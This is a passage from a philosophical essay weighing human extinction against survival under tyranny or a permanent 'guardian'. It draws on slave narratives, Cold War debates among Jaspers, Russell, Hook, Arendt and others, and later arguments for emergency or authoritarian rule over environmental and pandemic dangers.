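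*Democratising Risk* objects to defining existential risk by lost value, because this ties the study of extinction to one system of values. It favours keeping the ethics of extinction separate from the ethics of different forms of society. Using separate names for extinction risk and the risk of a bad society would at least make the trade-off between them visible. For example, a law might lower the risk of a plague but raise the risk of tyranny. People may weigh those risks very differently, and a single figure for existential risk hides this.

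### Whether an unfree life can be worse than none

In the 1950s, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers weighed the atom bomb against totalitarian rule, which he thought would leave people without a life worth living. People who have lived without freedom are better placed to judge, and some have shared his view. Frederick Douglass, who was born into slavery in Maryland, wrote in his 1845 *Narrative* that he often regretted his own existence, and that he had no doubt he would have killed himself or done something to get himself killed if he had not had the hope of being free.

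Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, described a more divided state of mind in *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861). She sometimes wished that her baby son would die in infancy. When he fell seriously ill, she prayed for his life more earnestly than she had ever prayed for his death, and he recovered. She then wrote that death was better than slavery. It would be wrong to treat either the prayer or that statement alone as her real opinion.

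Both writers described whippings, sexual threats and the sale of children, as well as the loss of liberty. Their testimony is strong evidence that a life in bondage can be unbearable, but weaker evidence about a comfortable life in bondage. Jacobs did address comfort, writing that she would much rather have her children half starved in Ireland than be the most pampered slaves in America. Her comparison of poverty in freedom with comfort in slavery supports a low value for *g*, but it doesn't imply that the pampered children should never have been born.

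Douglass's remark about hope bears more directly on lock-in. The hope of escaping kept him alive, and he did escape. In a permanently guarded world, nobody could reasonably have that hope. People there might suffer much less than Douglass did and still lack what made his life endurable, though those who have never wanted to leave may not need it.

Most people who have lived under tyrannies have carried on living, and many have had children. This is some evidence that they thought life worth having, but they may also have feared death, believed suicide was a sin or had no way of avoiding pregnancy. A decision to stay alive also doesn't show that the life was worth starting, because people who already exist have friends to look after and plans to finish, while no one has a stake in being created.

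Contentment is also hard to interpret because people often stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive, and the economist Amartya Sen warned that people who have been deprived all their lives may report being satisfied with very little. The subjects of the guarded world would grow up with no experience of self-government, and perhaps with no books about it. If they said they didn't miss it, that would be weak evidence that they had lost nothing.

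However, dismissing their testimony would be a mistake. People who become paralysed often adapt too, and many come to rate their lives much more highly than others expect. Few of us would tell them they are wrong. A subject who says she enjoys her garden and loves her brother really does, whatever she has been taught about elections. Adaptation gives us a reason to suspect that a free life would have been better for her, but no reason to think that her life contains more bad than good. Anyone who overruled her on that point and let humanity die out for her descendants' sake would be treating her much as the guardian does.

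It seems that a cruel tyranny could be worse than nothing for its subjects, but a mild one probably would not be. Crisp observes in *Would Extinction be so Bad?* that extinction could be good for some individuals even if most people's lives are good, and any guarded world would contain such individuals. A few philosophers go much further. Knutsson quotes Joseph Mendola's view that "our real world is in fact worse than nothing". If Mendola is right, a free century is also worth less than zero. Extinction then ranks first, and a guardian's main fault might be that it keeps people alive for longer.

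### Keeping options open

Even someone who thinks that centuries of safe but unfree life under a guardian are worthless can have a reason to prefer them to extinction, since the guardian may one day lose power. Ord tells Fitch that people usually learn by trial and error, but that there is no next time after an existential catastrophe. This is always true of extinction, but it is true of tyranny only if the tyranny is locked in.

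The value of waiting depends on how likely the regime is to fall. Suppose a guarded century is worth 0 and the guarded world runs a 0.1% risk of extinction per century. If it becomes free, its future is worth 100, like that of the free world in the first model. With a 1% chance of liberation per century, humanity has about a 91% chance of eventually becoming free, so the guarded world is worth about 91. If the chance of liberation is 0.1% per century, it is worth 50, and if it is 0.01%, about 9. Under complete lock-in, the guarded world is worth 0.

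This is a strong argument for preferring a guarded world to extinction, because even a very stable regime would leave some hope of liberation. It can also justify enduring a world that is, for now, worse than nothing. Each guarded century is then bad in itself but brings a chance of liberation and a future worth 100. If that chance is 0.1%, waiting is worthwhile as long as a guarded century is no worse than −0.1. But most of the people who live through those centuries would die before anyone was free. It is a lot to ask forty generations to live in misery so that a later one may be free, especially if they never agreed to it.

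The same argument doesn't support choosing the guarded world over the free one. In these examples the hope of liberation is worth at most 100, which the free world already has. The free world also keeps more options open while it lasts, since free people can set up a guardian later if they find the dangers growing, but the guardian's subjects can't decide to go back. Ord warns Fitch that institutions determined never to fail even once might "protectively overreach" and diminish humanity's potential in a different way, without anyone noticing. But if the risk of extinction is 1% per century, putting off the decision for a century means a 1% chance that nobody will be left to make it.

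## The Cold War argument over extinction and totalitarian rule

In the 1950s, the choice between extinction and an unfree world began to look practical. The United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs. Many people in the West feared that resisting the Soviet Union would lead to a war that killed everyone, and that disarming would lead to Soviet rule of the whole world. Philosophers argued in books, magazines and radio talks about which would be worse.

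### Jaspers and the life worth living

Karl Jaspers had reason to take both extinction and totalitarian rule seriously. The Nazis had marked him for a concentration camp, and the American army saved him and his wife by capturing Heidelberg in 1945, according to a review of his work in TIME's *Books* (1961). *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (Andrén, 2019) describes a 1956 radio talk in which Jaspers told Germans that humanity could now annihilate itself and most likely would. Two years later he expanded the talk into a book, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*, in which he compared the bomb with totalitarian rule: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living."

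Bousquet (2024) explains in *Nuclear existentialism* that Jaspers, drawing on Hannah Arendt's study of Nazi and Soviet rule, saw totalitarianism as the negation of the human potential for freedom rather than as an ordinary dictatorship. Jaspers wrote that people under complete totalitarian rule would not even have the life of animals in nature, and that their own technology would consume them.

Jaspers made it fairly plain that he thought people could accept a risk of extinction for the sake of freedom. In a passage that Bousquet quotes, he writes that "individual life as well as all life" can be "staked and sacrificed" for a life worth living. To sacrifice something is to lose it, so he accepted more than a risk. He also refused to treat surrender to totalitarian rule as an acceptable way to escape the bomb.

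But he did not want anyone to start a nuclear war. He hoped that fear of the bomb would change people inwardly and that states would then learn to cooperate. He also thought neither disaster was certain. As TIME reports, he pointed out that using one bomb might not lead to using them all, that some people might survive, and that an enslaved humanity might eventually recover its freedom.

Jaspers meant this as a remedy for despair, but it undermines his decision to weigh the two dangers equally, since nobody can recover from extinction. To treat them as equal, he would have to think that recovery from totalitarian rule was hardly possible, or that the years without freedom would be bad enough to outweigh the hope of recovery.

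Elsewhere in the book, Jaspers says that man must grow in freedom or "he forfeits his right to live". This is hard to accept, because a child born in a labour camp has not forfeited that right.

### Russell against Hook

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell took the opposite view. Christianity Today (1958) repeated a report that he and the writer Philip Toynbee expected nuclear disarmament to lead to Communist domination, but preferred this to the prospect of nuclear war. Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist who had become a fierce anti-Communist, argued against such views in "A Foreign Policy for Survival". The article appeared in the April 7, 1958 issue of *The New Leader*, according to BRACERS (2004), the catalogue of Russell's letters. Russell replied, and the argument continued into July, when the magazine published his "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand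 Russell Retreats", according to another BRACERS entry.

Russell wanted both sides to disarm by agreement. If that proved impossible, he thought Communist rule over the whole world would be a lesser evil than a war that might exterminate humanity. His main reason was that extinction is permanent, whereas tyrannies eventually soften or fall.

Hook was prepared to risk nuclear war, and he restated his reasons in *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in the magazine *Partisan Review*. Hook (1962) wrote that the stakes were people's freedom to choose their own way of life and "to say 'no' to tyranny". He admitted that Western countries contained many injustices, but thought people could remove them as long as governments depended on freely given consent.

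Hook also denied that a nuclear war would probably destroy mankind, and he was convinced that there would be no such war if the free world was ready to fight one. He argued that surrender might not even keep people alive, because once China had nuclear weapons, the Communist powers might turn on each other and the West could end up "both Red and Dead". An article in The Spectator (1958) similarly warned that people who gave up liberty in order to survive might die anyway. The fear of conflict between the Communist powers had some basis, since Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969.

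Hook argued that the past was a poor guide to how long tyranny would last. People who resisted Hitler had help from countries he did not control, but a Communist world government would have no outside enemies. It could organise fake resistance groups to trap its opponents. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered rebels, and everyone who had favoured disarming to avoid destruction would have the same reason to hand the rebels over. He had put this point more personally against Russell, warning that a disarmed West could not refuse if the Russians demanded an individual, even Hook himself.

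Most of their disagreement was therefore about facts:

| Question | Russell | Hook |
|---|---|---|
| Would a nuclear war destroy humanity? | It might well | Probably not |
| Would readiness to fight prevent the war? | Too unreliable to depend on | Yes |
| Would Communist rule keep humanity alive? | More likely than a nuclear war would | Perhaps not, because Communist states might fight each other |
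| Would people ever get rid of it? | Yes, in time | Perhaps not, because it could crush any resistance |
| Is survival worth having on any terms? | It is better than extinction if tyranny will pass | No |

Only the last row is about value, and a person's answer to it does not determine which policy to support. Someone who cared only about survival but accepted Hook's estimates would keep the bomb, because it offered the best chance of staying alive. Someone who valued only freedom but accepted Russell's estimates might surrender and wait for the tyranny to fall. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Russell himself favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of them. He could reject such threats once both sides had hydrogen bombs without changing his mind about the value of liberty.

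They did disagree somewhat about value. Hook once wrote that people who think life is worth living no matter what have composed their own "epitaph of infamy", because they would betray anyone to stay alive. In the symposium, he asked why resisting Communism should be wicked if resisting Hitler was justified. He anticipated the obvious reply that those who died fighting Hitler expected a free world to outlive them. His first answer was that people resisting Communism could still expect this, which is another factual claim.

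Russell preferred Communist rule to extinction because he expected Communist rule to end. He did not say that life was worth living under all conditions. A choice between certain extinction and permanent tyranny would test Russell's and Hook's values most clearly, but their arguments don't address it, because Russell assumed that tyranny is temporary and Hook assumed that extinction is unlikely.

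The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 doesn't show that Russell was right about tyranny, because the Soviet Union had rich and free rivals, which Hook said a Communist world government would lack. Nor does the absence of a nuclear war between the two sides show that Hook was right about deterrence, since the world could have got through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by luck even if the danger was great.

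Hook was probably right that a nuclear war in 1958 would have left survivors. Bousquet notes that human extinction became conceivable in practice only with the larger arsenals of the mid-1960s. Even today, Ord puts the chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe this century at only about one in a thousand. But a war that killed hundreds of millions would still have been dreadful, and free institutions might not have survived it.

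### Arendt on the two slogans

Hannah Arendt, the political theorist on whom Jaspers had drawn, thought that politics exists for the sake of freedom. *On Revolution* (Arendt, 1963) describes freedom versus tyranny as the oldest political cause and the only one left. By freedom she meant acting and speaking among equals in public, which is more than being left alone to enjoy private life. The book ends with Sophocles' *Oedipus at Colonus*, whose chorus sings that it is best never to be born. Arendt finds an answer in the words of Theseus, the legendary founder of Athens. She says that the city, as a place for free deeds and living words, allowed ordinary people to bear life's burden.

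When the editors of *Partisan Review* asked whether the issues of the Cold War were worth a nuclear war, Arendt (1962) rejected the usual terms of the debate, even though one might expect someone with her views to prefer death to total rule. She compared choosing between "better dead than red" and "better red than dead" to trying to square the circle.

Her main objection to "better dead than red" is that risking one's own life for the freedom of one's country and its later generations is very different from risking the existence of the human species. She also traced the slogan to an ancient belief that slaves are not human, so that people who lose their freedom lose their human nature. She thought nobody in the debate could honestly claim to believe this. She considered "better red than dead" no improvement, writing that to say it was to sign one's own death sentence before anyone had passed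 it.

In *On Revolution*, Arendt accused both camps of bad faith. People who said "better dead than red" privately expected civilisation to survive the war, and those who said "better red than dead" privately thought slavery would not be so bad or last forever. She made an exception for Jaspers, whose book was the only discussion she knew that faced both the horrors of nuclear weapons and the threat of totalitarianism.

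These private expectations are close to what Hook and Russell said openly. It seems unfair to call that bad faith, since a person can honestly believe that a war would leave survivors or that a tyranny will fall. But Arendt was right that someone who relies on such a belief has not told us what to do if it is false.

Her remark about slaves is more of a problem for Jaspers than she acknowledged, because he did think that total rule would eliminate a truly human life. Perhaps he could answer that total rule is much worse than slavery. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt had described the concentration camps as an attempt to destroy people's capacity to do anything unexpected, and one can believe that Auschwitz did this to many of its prisoners without believing that a slave in a Roman household was less than human. But the comfortable guarded world is more like the household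 than the camp, so Jaspers's argument gives little reason to prefer extinction to it.

Arendt's account of politics also gives no reason to prefer extinction to totalitarian rule. Even if politics exists for the sake of freedom, people may have other reasons to exist. Similarly, hospitals exist for the sake of health, but a town that loses its hospital is not therefore better off without inhabitants.

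### Choosing for everyone else

The philosopher Günther Anders found Jaspers's talk of sacrifice unconscionable. According to Bousquet, Anders thought that volunteering millions of other people for collective suicide was murder. A man who would rather die than live under a dictator may risk his own life in a revolt, but he has no right to sacrifice his neighbours.

A defender of Jaspers could reply that surrender also decides for other people. A government that surrenders may condemn its citizens and their descendants to a tyranny that many of them would have died to prevent. That is true, but extinction takes away far more choice, because it leaves nobody to choose anything. Under a tyranny, those who would rather live can live, and those who would rather die can usually resist at the cost of their lives, though resisting may be very hard, especially if the regime punishes rebels' families.

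A majority's preferences do not change this. If nine people in ten sincerely would rather die than live without freedom, they may act on that preference themselves, but it gives them no right to kill the tenth. In 1958, a war that destroyed humanity would also have killed farmers in India and Brazil, whose governments had no part in the quarrel. A few officials would have made the decision, which would be a strange way to defend government by consent. The political scientist Robert Dahl later described such officials' control over nuclear weapons as guardianship.

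"Murder" fairly describes launching weapons that one knows will kill everyone, but it is less clearly the right word for taking a small risk of doing so. Every country that fights a defensive war endangers children who never agreed to it, yet most people think Britain was right to fight on in 1940. If Hook was correct that readiness to fight would prevent a war, keeping the bomb made people safer. Using it after deterrence had failed would be much harder to justify, since by then there might be no freedom left to protect.

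Extinction would kill the living but not the unborn, and if Finneron-Burns is right, it would not wrong the unborn either. Anders therefore can't simply count future generations as murder victims. Sparing them a life under tyranny would be a kindness only if that life would be worse than no life at all, and people in 1958 could not be sure of that, especially if Jaspers was right that freedom might return.

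Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international relations who greatly admired Jaspers's book, raised another problem for the idea of sacrifice. Bousquet explains that Morgenthau thought people can give their deaths meaning by dying for a cause, and can hope to live on in memory or in what their civilisation achieves. A nuclear war would remove these consolations by destroying the societies that could remember anyone.

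One could object that a sacrifice can be noble even if nobody benefits from it or remembers it. The Jewish fighters in the Warsaw ghetto in 1943 had almost no hope of winning, but few people think their revolt was pointless. However, they chose to fight, whereas a family killed in their sleep by a missile has not chosen to sacrifice anything. Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* (1962) argued that when past communities fought to the death, the victims' bravery at least responded to the killers' cruelty. Nobody has a chance to be brave when millions of people are killed within seconds.

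### Schell on the condition of all values

In an essay for Dissent (1956), Anders wrote that people used to say all men are mortal but now had to say mankind as a whole could be exterminated. He also thought it was a mistake to call the bomb a means to anything, because using it might leave nobody with any ends, including the end it was supposed to serve.

The American journalist Jonathan Schell developed a similar idea in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), one of the most widely read books of the anti-nuclear movement. He argued that everything people value, including liberty and justice, exists only within human life, so people should not weigh humanity against these values as if it were just another one of them. In his view, sacrificing humanity for freedom makes no sense because it would end freedom too.

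This is a good argument against destroying humanity in order to promote freedom. It is tempting to draw a much larger conclusion from it:

1. Nothing that people value can exist unless humanity survives.
2. So humanity's survival is more valuable than anything else.

But the second claim does not follow. You may need a ticket to hear a concert, but the ticket isn't worth more than the music, and it's worthless if the orchestra cancels. Likewise, if survival is valuable only because it makes freedom possible, then survival in a permanently unfree world has no value.

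Someone who thinks an unfree future contains nothing of value will prefer a free future with a 10% risk of extinction to certain survival under a tyrant. That person can agree with Schell that every value depends on survival and still agree with Jaspers that people may risk everyone's survival for freedom.

Schell could answer that even an unfree world contains friendship, music and some hope of liberation. These goods are real, but on this view survival has only as much value as they do. He could also say, as Frick does, that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. That is a separate claim, and it doesn't follow from the fact that other values depend on survival. All future human cruelty depends on survival too. Everything people value also depends on breathable air, but nobody infers that air is the supreme good.

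Schell treated even a risk of extinction as having infinite weight. He reasoned that a fraction of infinity is still infinity, so once people know that a nuclear war might end the species, they must act as if they knew it would. This principle is hard to use in making decisions. No policy reduces the risk to zero, and if Hook was right about China, even unilateral disarmament carried some risk. If every risk of extinction counts as an infinite loss, all policies are equally bad. If people should instead choose the policy with the lowest risk, they would have to accept a world dictatorship that made extinction even slightly less likely. Schell wanted people to abolish nuclear weapons and find a new way of conducting politics, but this argument gives him no reason to reject the dictatorship.

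### Kateb's argument from individual rights

George Kateb, an American political theorist, tried to show that people who start from individual rights should also oppose extinction. In essays he wrote in the 1980s and collected in *The Inner Ocean* (1992), he argued that no government may use nuclear weapons. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments exist to protect the rights of individuals, and they have no authority to do anything that would destroy those rights on a massive scale.
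2. Any use of nuclear weapons, however limited, could escalate until it killed everyone.
3. Killing everyone would destroy all the rights of every living person.
4. So no government may use nuclear weapons, even to defend a free society.

The premise about escalation is debatable, because a single small weapon used against a ship at sea might not lead to anything further, though nobody could be certain. The rest of the argument gives liberals a reason to reject Jaspers's conclusion without denying that liberty matters more than bare survival. A government defends free institutions for the sake of the people who live under them, and it can't defend those people by killing them.

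It is much less clear that rights create a duty to preserve humanity. Rights forbid people to exterminate one another, but no one violates a right if the last generation freely decides not to have children. People might also owe one another protection from an asteroid, but only for the sake of those it would kill. Kateb thought that rights were not enough. He also hoped that people would become attached to existence as such, human and natural, even though so much of it is painful and unjust. He drew on Emerson, Whitman, Nietzsche and Heidegger to support this attachment, which moves his position some way toward valuing humanity for its own sake.

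Rights also forbid enslaving people to keep them alive, but a government whose only options are nuclear war and submission may still have a permissible choice, because what it does is different from what it fails to prevent. It would kill people by launching its missiles, whereas if it submitted, the conqueror would be the one violating their rights. A person who takes rights seriously could therefore regard submission as a terrible loss and still think it the only permissible choice.

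This reasoning does not carry over to the guarded world. During the Cold War, an enemy would have imposed the tyranny, and the defenders of freedom would have helped to cause the extinction. The people who set up a guardian, by contrast, would themselves take away everyone's liberty to prevent a catastrophe that someone else might cause, such as a terrorist with an engineered virus. Anyone who argues from people's rights that submitting to a conqueror was better than starting a nuclear war can still refuse to create a guardian, even if refusing makes extinction somewhat more likely.

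## Emergency rule in the name of survival

Governments that suspend liberty in a crisis nearly always promise to restore it afterwards, which makes emergency rule easier to defend than rule by a permanent guardian. Since the late 1960s, some writers have argued that environmental danger could justify large-scale coercion. In 2020, many governments restricted everyday freedoms because of COVID-19. Both cases raise the question of whether a threat to survival cancels people's claims to liberty or only justifies limiting some of them for a while.

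### Jonas and genuine human life

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that technology had changed what people are responsible for. Older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, concerned people who were alive at the same time, but a modern society can ruin the lives of people born centuries later. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), Jonas wrote that people now alive have "more than a prudential duty" to see that the species survives. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he turned this into a rule that the effects of what we do must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in The Transnational's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, 2023).

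Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, traces the argument behind the rule. Jonas thinks purposes exist throughout living nature, not only in human minds, because even a simple organism tries to stay alive. He finds it intuitively certain that having purposes is infinitely better than having none. In his view, only human beings can take responsibility for other living things, and their first duty, which is unconditional, is to ensure that beings with this capacity continue to exist. Jonas allows that an individual might have a right to commit suicide, but he thinks humanity has no such right.

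Jonas admits that his starting point is an axiom, and perhaps a matter of "ultimate metaphysical choice". Someone who doesn't share the intuition has little reason to accept the rest. Even someone who does may doubt the last step, because foxes and oak trees would still have purposes without us, and if no one capable of responsibility existed, no one would be neglecting a responsibility.

The word "genuine" adds a second requirement. Jonas says that people must never gamble with either the existence or the essence of humanity, so his rule also excludes a future in which people survive but lose their dignity or their capacity for responsibility. Frick similarly asks for a humanity that flourishes rather than merely carries on. Jonas goes further by considering descendants who have lost their dignity and don't mind. "The absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation," he writes,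 in a passage from Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*. He would not have concluded that all was well in the guarded world because its subjects were content.

The rule is harder to apply because it protects two things. Suppose free people run a 10% risk of destroying themselves, while a guardian would run a 10% risk of turning them into creatures who can no longer take responsibility for anything. The rule forbids both gambles, but people have to choose one. Jonas's first imperative was that there should be a humanity at all, which seems to favour the guardian, at least if people could later recover what it had taken from them.

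### Jonas on well-meaning tyranny

Jonas saw advantages in a benevolent, well-informed tyranny, because an autocrat can impose sacrifices that people would never impose on themselves. Jonas expected the future to require more and more such sacrifices, and he considered whether communist governments might be better than capitalist ones at enforcing austerity. Dinneen reports that he also wondered whether politics might need a "new Machiavelli" who taught in secret, and whether leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good, as in Plato's "noble lie".

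Jonas also gave reasons against it in the same book. He wrote that despotism corrupts people morally, and he praised political liberty, although he regarded liberal systems as a compromise. Marianna Gensabella Furnari, a critic whom Dinneen discusses, thinks the noble lie contradicts the rest of Jonas's ethics because it uses coercion to impose a responsibility that people should take on freely.

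Dinneen defends Jonas by reading his remarks about tyranny as a warning. Jonas believed that imagining disasters helps people see what they value, and he wanted them to change their habits willingly before someone forced them to. This reading is plausible, since a philosopher who planned to deceive the public would be unlikely to announce it in a book. But it leaves open what should happen if people ignore the warning. In *The Limits of Tolerance and Responsibility*, Kolednjak reads Jonas more strictly, as holding that tolerance is unjustified when it endangers the long-term conditions of human life.

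Jonas's own model of responsibility gives a better reason to distrust a permanent guardian. He modeled all responsibility on a parent's care for a child, and parents pull a toddler out of the road without asking her permission. But good parents also raise their children to manage without them one day, so a government that took this model seriously would have to prepare its subjects to dismiss it.

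### Cows, scarcity and ships in danger

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made a more down-to-earth case for coercion in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (*Science*, 1968). He imagined herders who share a pasture. Suppose there are ten, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $200 of damage to the grass, a loss all ten share equally. The owner gains $100 and loses only $20, so he buys the cow, although the group is $100 worse off. The others do the same until the pasture is bare.

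Hardin thought it useless to appeal to the herders' consciences, because those who responded would lose out to those who didn't. He proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", and gave taxes and parking fines as ordinary examples. He also applied the argument to having children. In *Crise climática*, a translation of their essay *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, Lazar and Wallace (2025) point out that he called the freedom to breed intolerable in one of his subheadings.

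Mutual agreement separates Hardin's proposal from guardianship, because herders who vote for a limit on cows can also vote to change it. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel forbade its citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and its common land survived for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many such cases to show that people can often protect a commons without selling it or handing it to a distant state.

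In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that population growth, nuclear weapons and the environmental limits to industry would force painful cuts in consumption. He doubted that whole nations would vote for these cuts in time, and thought that governments able to command obedience far better than a democracy might be unavoidable and even necessary for survival. He also predicted that frightened people would obey, because everyone's long childhood leaves them ready to follow strong leaders. That may be true, but people's readiness to obey doesn't show that the leaders would have a right to rule.

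William Ophuls, a political scientist, argued in the 1970s that liberal democracy developed during a few centuries of unusual abundance, when people could settle their quarrels by producing more. Once resources became scarce again, people would face Hobbes's choice between a strong sovereign and a war over what was left. Like Plato, Ophuls compared society to a ship, and he argued that the more dangerous the voyage, the more reason the passengers have to leave the steering to the few who know how to sail.

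However, passengers choose where they are going, and a shipping company can dismiss a captain who drinks. Expertise about the climate isn't enough to decide how to divide the costs between miners and commuters, or how much comfort people should give up for their great-grandchildren. A danger at sea also ends when the ship reaches port, whereas Ophuls expected scarcity to last.

Events since then have not settled the dispute. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world sovereign forcing them to. They have done much worse at cutting carbon emissions, which come from almost everything people do. So free countries can sometimes manage a shared danger, but not reliably.

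### The tyranny of survival

Daniel Callahan, an American philosopher and a founder of bioethics, had followed the arguments about population closely. He wrote *The Tyranny of Survival* (1973) because he was alarmed by what people were willing to do for the sake of survival. Kirkus Reviews (1973) described one of its main themes as the conflict between the collective urge to survive and individual human rights.

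Callahan's examples included the detention of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, apartheid in South Africa, and the Nazis' claim to be saving the Aryan race. He also mentioned that the biologist Paul Ehrlich was willing to consider compulsory abortion and denying food aid to countries that did not control their populations. Many of these appeals to survival were dishonest or absurd, but Callahan also worried about honest ones. If survival outranks every other value, any right is worth giving up for even a slightly better chance of survival.

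He concluded that if people could survive only by degrading themselves, they would have no moral reason to try. Surviving that way would be "the Pyrrhic victory to end all Pyrrhic victories". This is close to the view that humanity is an end in itself only under certain conditions, but avoiding degradation is a less demanding condition than preserving freedom, since a curfew restricts people without degrading them.

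Callahan was equally clear that ignoring survival would be a mistake. He accepted that people need to be alive to achieve anything, and he thought it would be "the defeat of all defeats" if they died out because they could not sensibly manage the need to survive. He also did not think that individual choice should always win. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Looking back* (2015) quotes a retrospective in which he recalled becoming known as an "autonomy-basher" because he objected to reducing all of ethics to free choice.

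Treating survival as one value among several rules out the two simplest policies, doing anything for survival and never restricting liberty. It doesn't determine how much liberty a given danger justifies taking away. But it helps with cases like Ehrlich's, where someone proposes a terrible measure against a disaster that never arrives, because a person who holds this view will at least ask how likely the disaster is and what else might prevent it.

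### Safety as the basis of legitimacy

The political theorist Ross Mittiga has tried to show that safety can take priority over democracy without making survival supreme in all circumstances. The argument of Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, goes roughly like this:

1. No government is legitimate unless it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future.
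2. Legitimate governments normally have to meet other standards too, such as democracy and respect for rights, but these standards vary between cultures and cannot last long without safety.
3. When the two conflict in an emergency, safety therefore comes first.
4. Climate change is such an emergency, or may soon become one.
5. So if democracy or individual rights prevent governments from dealing with it, legitimacy may require authoritarian measures.

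Mittiga describes how governments might make people eat less meat, censor climate denial, bar candidates with ties to polluting industries from public office, or set up bodies that could overturn a referendum against a carbon tax. He says that he is issuing a warning and does not endorse authoritarian rule. Poscharsky (2024), in *Democratic Legitimacy despite climate Emergency*, is not persuaded by this, because Mittiga chose to define legitimacy in a way that permits such rule.

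The second premise is true, but like Schell's argument about survival, it doesn't show that safety is more important than democracy, only that democracy depends on it. If governments may suspend democracy because it can't exist without safety, they must intend to restore it, since otherwise they are protecting the conditions for a democracy that will never return.

Safety also comes in degrees, and Mittiga's reasoning applies only to dangers grave enough to destroy the conditions democracy needs. A collapse of the food supply might do this, and human extinction certainly would, but many of the harms climate change is already causing would not. A heatwave that kills a thousand people is a disaster, but elections and courts can continue after it.

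Mittiga anticipates a reader who agrees with Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who asked for liberty or death. He answers that Henry was complaining about a government that used its power in normal times to maintain an artificial peace. Even if that is right, a person could take the same view in a real emergency, and Mittiga's answer doesn't show that this person would be wrong.

Other critics deny that authoritarian rule would keep people safe. Poscharsky argues that rulers can't protect anyone unless they know what is going on, so access to information is at least as fundamental as safety. Lazar and Wallace similarly argue that rulers who silence both enemies and supporters never hear that a policy is failing. In January 2020, for example, the police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, who had warned his colleagues about the illness later named COVID-19.

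People may also refuse to obey. According to Poscharsky's summary, Austrup's *Realist climate action* argues that rulers who ignore their citizens' preferences replace Hobbes's war of all against all with a war between rulers and subjects. Mittiga himself cites the French protests of 2018 against higher fuel taxes as an example of the public defeating climate policy. The protests could equally show what would happen on a larger scale if a government tried to impose such taxes without asking anyone.

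Lazar and Wallace say that democracies do more about climate change than authoritarian states, especially where there is little corruption. In his reply, *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) doubts this. He thinks the few existing studies show no clear advantage for either kind of government, and that corruption and economic development matter more. Anyone who wants to suspend democracy for the sake of the climate needs evidence that an authoritarian government would do better, and neither side in this exchange believes there is any.

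In the same reply, Mittiga makes clear that he would rather have more democracy. He favours disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies with legal authority, preferably with members chosen by lot. He also complains that Lazar and Wallace wrongly associated him with forced abortion and sterilisation. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace maintain that some people do hold climate authoritarian views.

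Although Mittiga begins with a line from John Locke about "the preservation of mankind", his argument also does not extend to the survival of humanity, because a government owes protection to its own citizens. A rich country could keep them safe for decades behind sea walls while doing nothing to prevent a global catastrophe, and it could even make one more likely by building dangerous weapons.

### Bare life in the pandemic

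In March 2020, when Italy was in lockdown, the philosopher Giorgio Agamben complained in *Clarifications* that his fellow citizens were giving up everything, including their work, friendships, affections, and religious and political beliefs, to avoid falling ill. He wrote that the dead had no right to a funeral and that neighbours had become possible sources of infection, and he found it strange that the churches said so little about this. He asked what becomes of a society with "no value other than that of survival".

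Agamben calls what people were protecting "bare life", meaning life reduced to biological existence, without the relationships and activities that make it a human life. In a text signed on 11 May, Agamben (2020) asked whether a society governed by health security could "still be defined as human". Jonas used the same kind of thought to explain what technology must not destroy, but Agamben applied it to a measure meant to keep people alive.

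Agamben's complaint about funerals deserves more sympathy than it received. Many people died alone, and their families will never have another chance to say goodbye. The people who made the rules sometimes wrote as if only the length of a life mattered. But Agamben had written in February that the epidemic was an invention, and he later called health security "presumably completely fictitious". Whether a restriction is justified depends heavily on how many people would otherwise die. The Hedgehog Review (2020) accused him of jumping to conclusions and of using the world to explain his theory.

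Critical Legal Thinking's *Must Society be Defended from Agamben?* (2020) replies that nobody can enjoy friends or family after death, so it seems right to put survival first "in times of need". This is a good reason to give up some social gatherings for a short time, but as a general principle it would justify too much, because people are always at some risk of dying and so could never stop putting survival first.

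Another reply to Agamben is that people were moved by the human bonds he thought had disappeared, not by attachment to bare life. A healthy student who stayed at home to protect her grandfather gave up some of her freedom because she loved him. Nurses risked their own lives to work in crowded wards.

Lockdowns could also protect freedom. Someone who dies at sixty loses every option she would have had afterwards, and someone with a weak heart could not move about freely while the virus was spreading, whatever the law allowed. Life under lockdown should therefore be compared with life in an uncontrolled epidemic, not with life in 2019. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Customer visits fell by about 60 percentage points, and the economists attributed only about seven of those points to legal restrictions,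 since most people were staying away because they were afraid.

This helps to justify some lockdowns but not every rule. If people would have stayed at home anyway, compulsion took less freedom from them than it seemed to, but it may also have saved fewer lives. It is hard to see how a ban on walking alone in the countryside made anyone freer. The gains and losses also fell on different people. A lockdown might have made an elderly widower safer, but not a child in a violent home. Schmidt's claim that reducing catastrophic risk usually protects freedom may be true of a whole population but false for that child.

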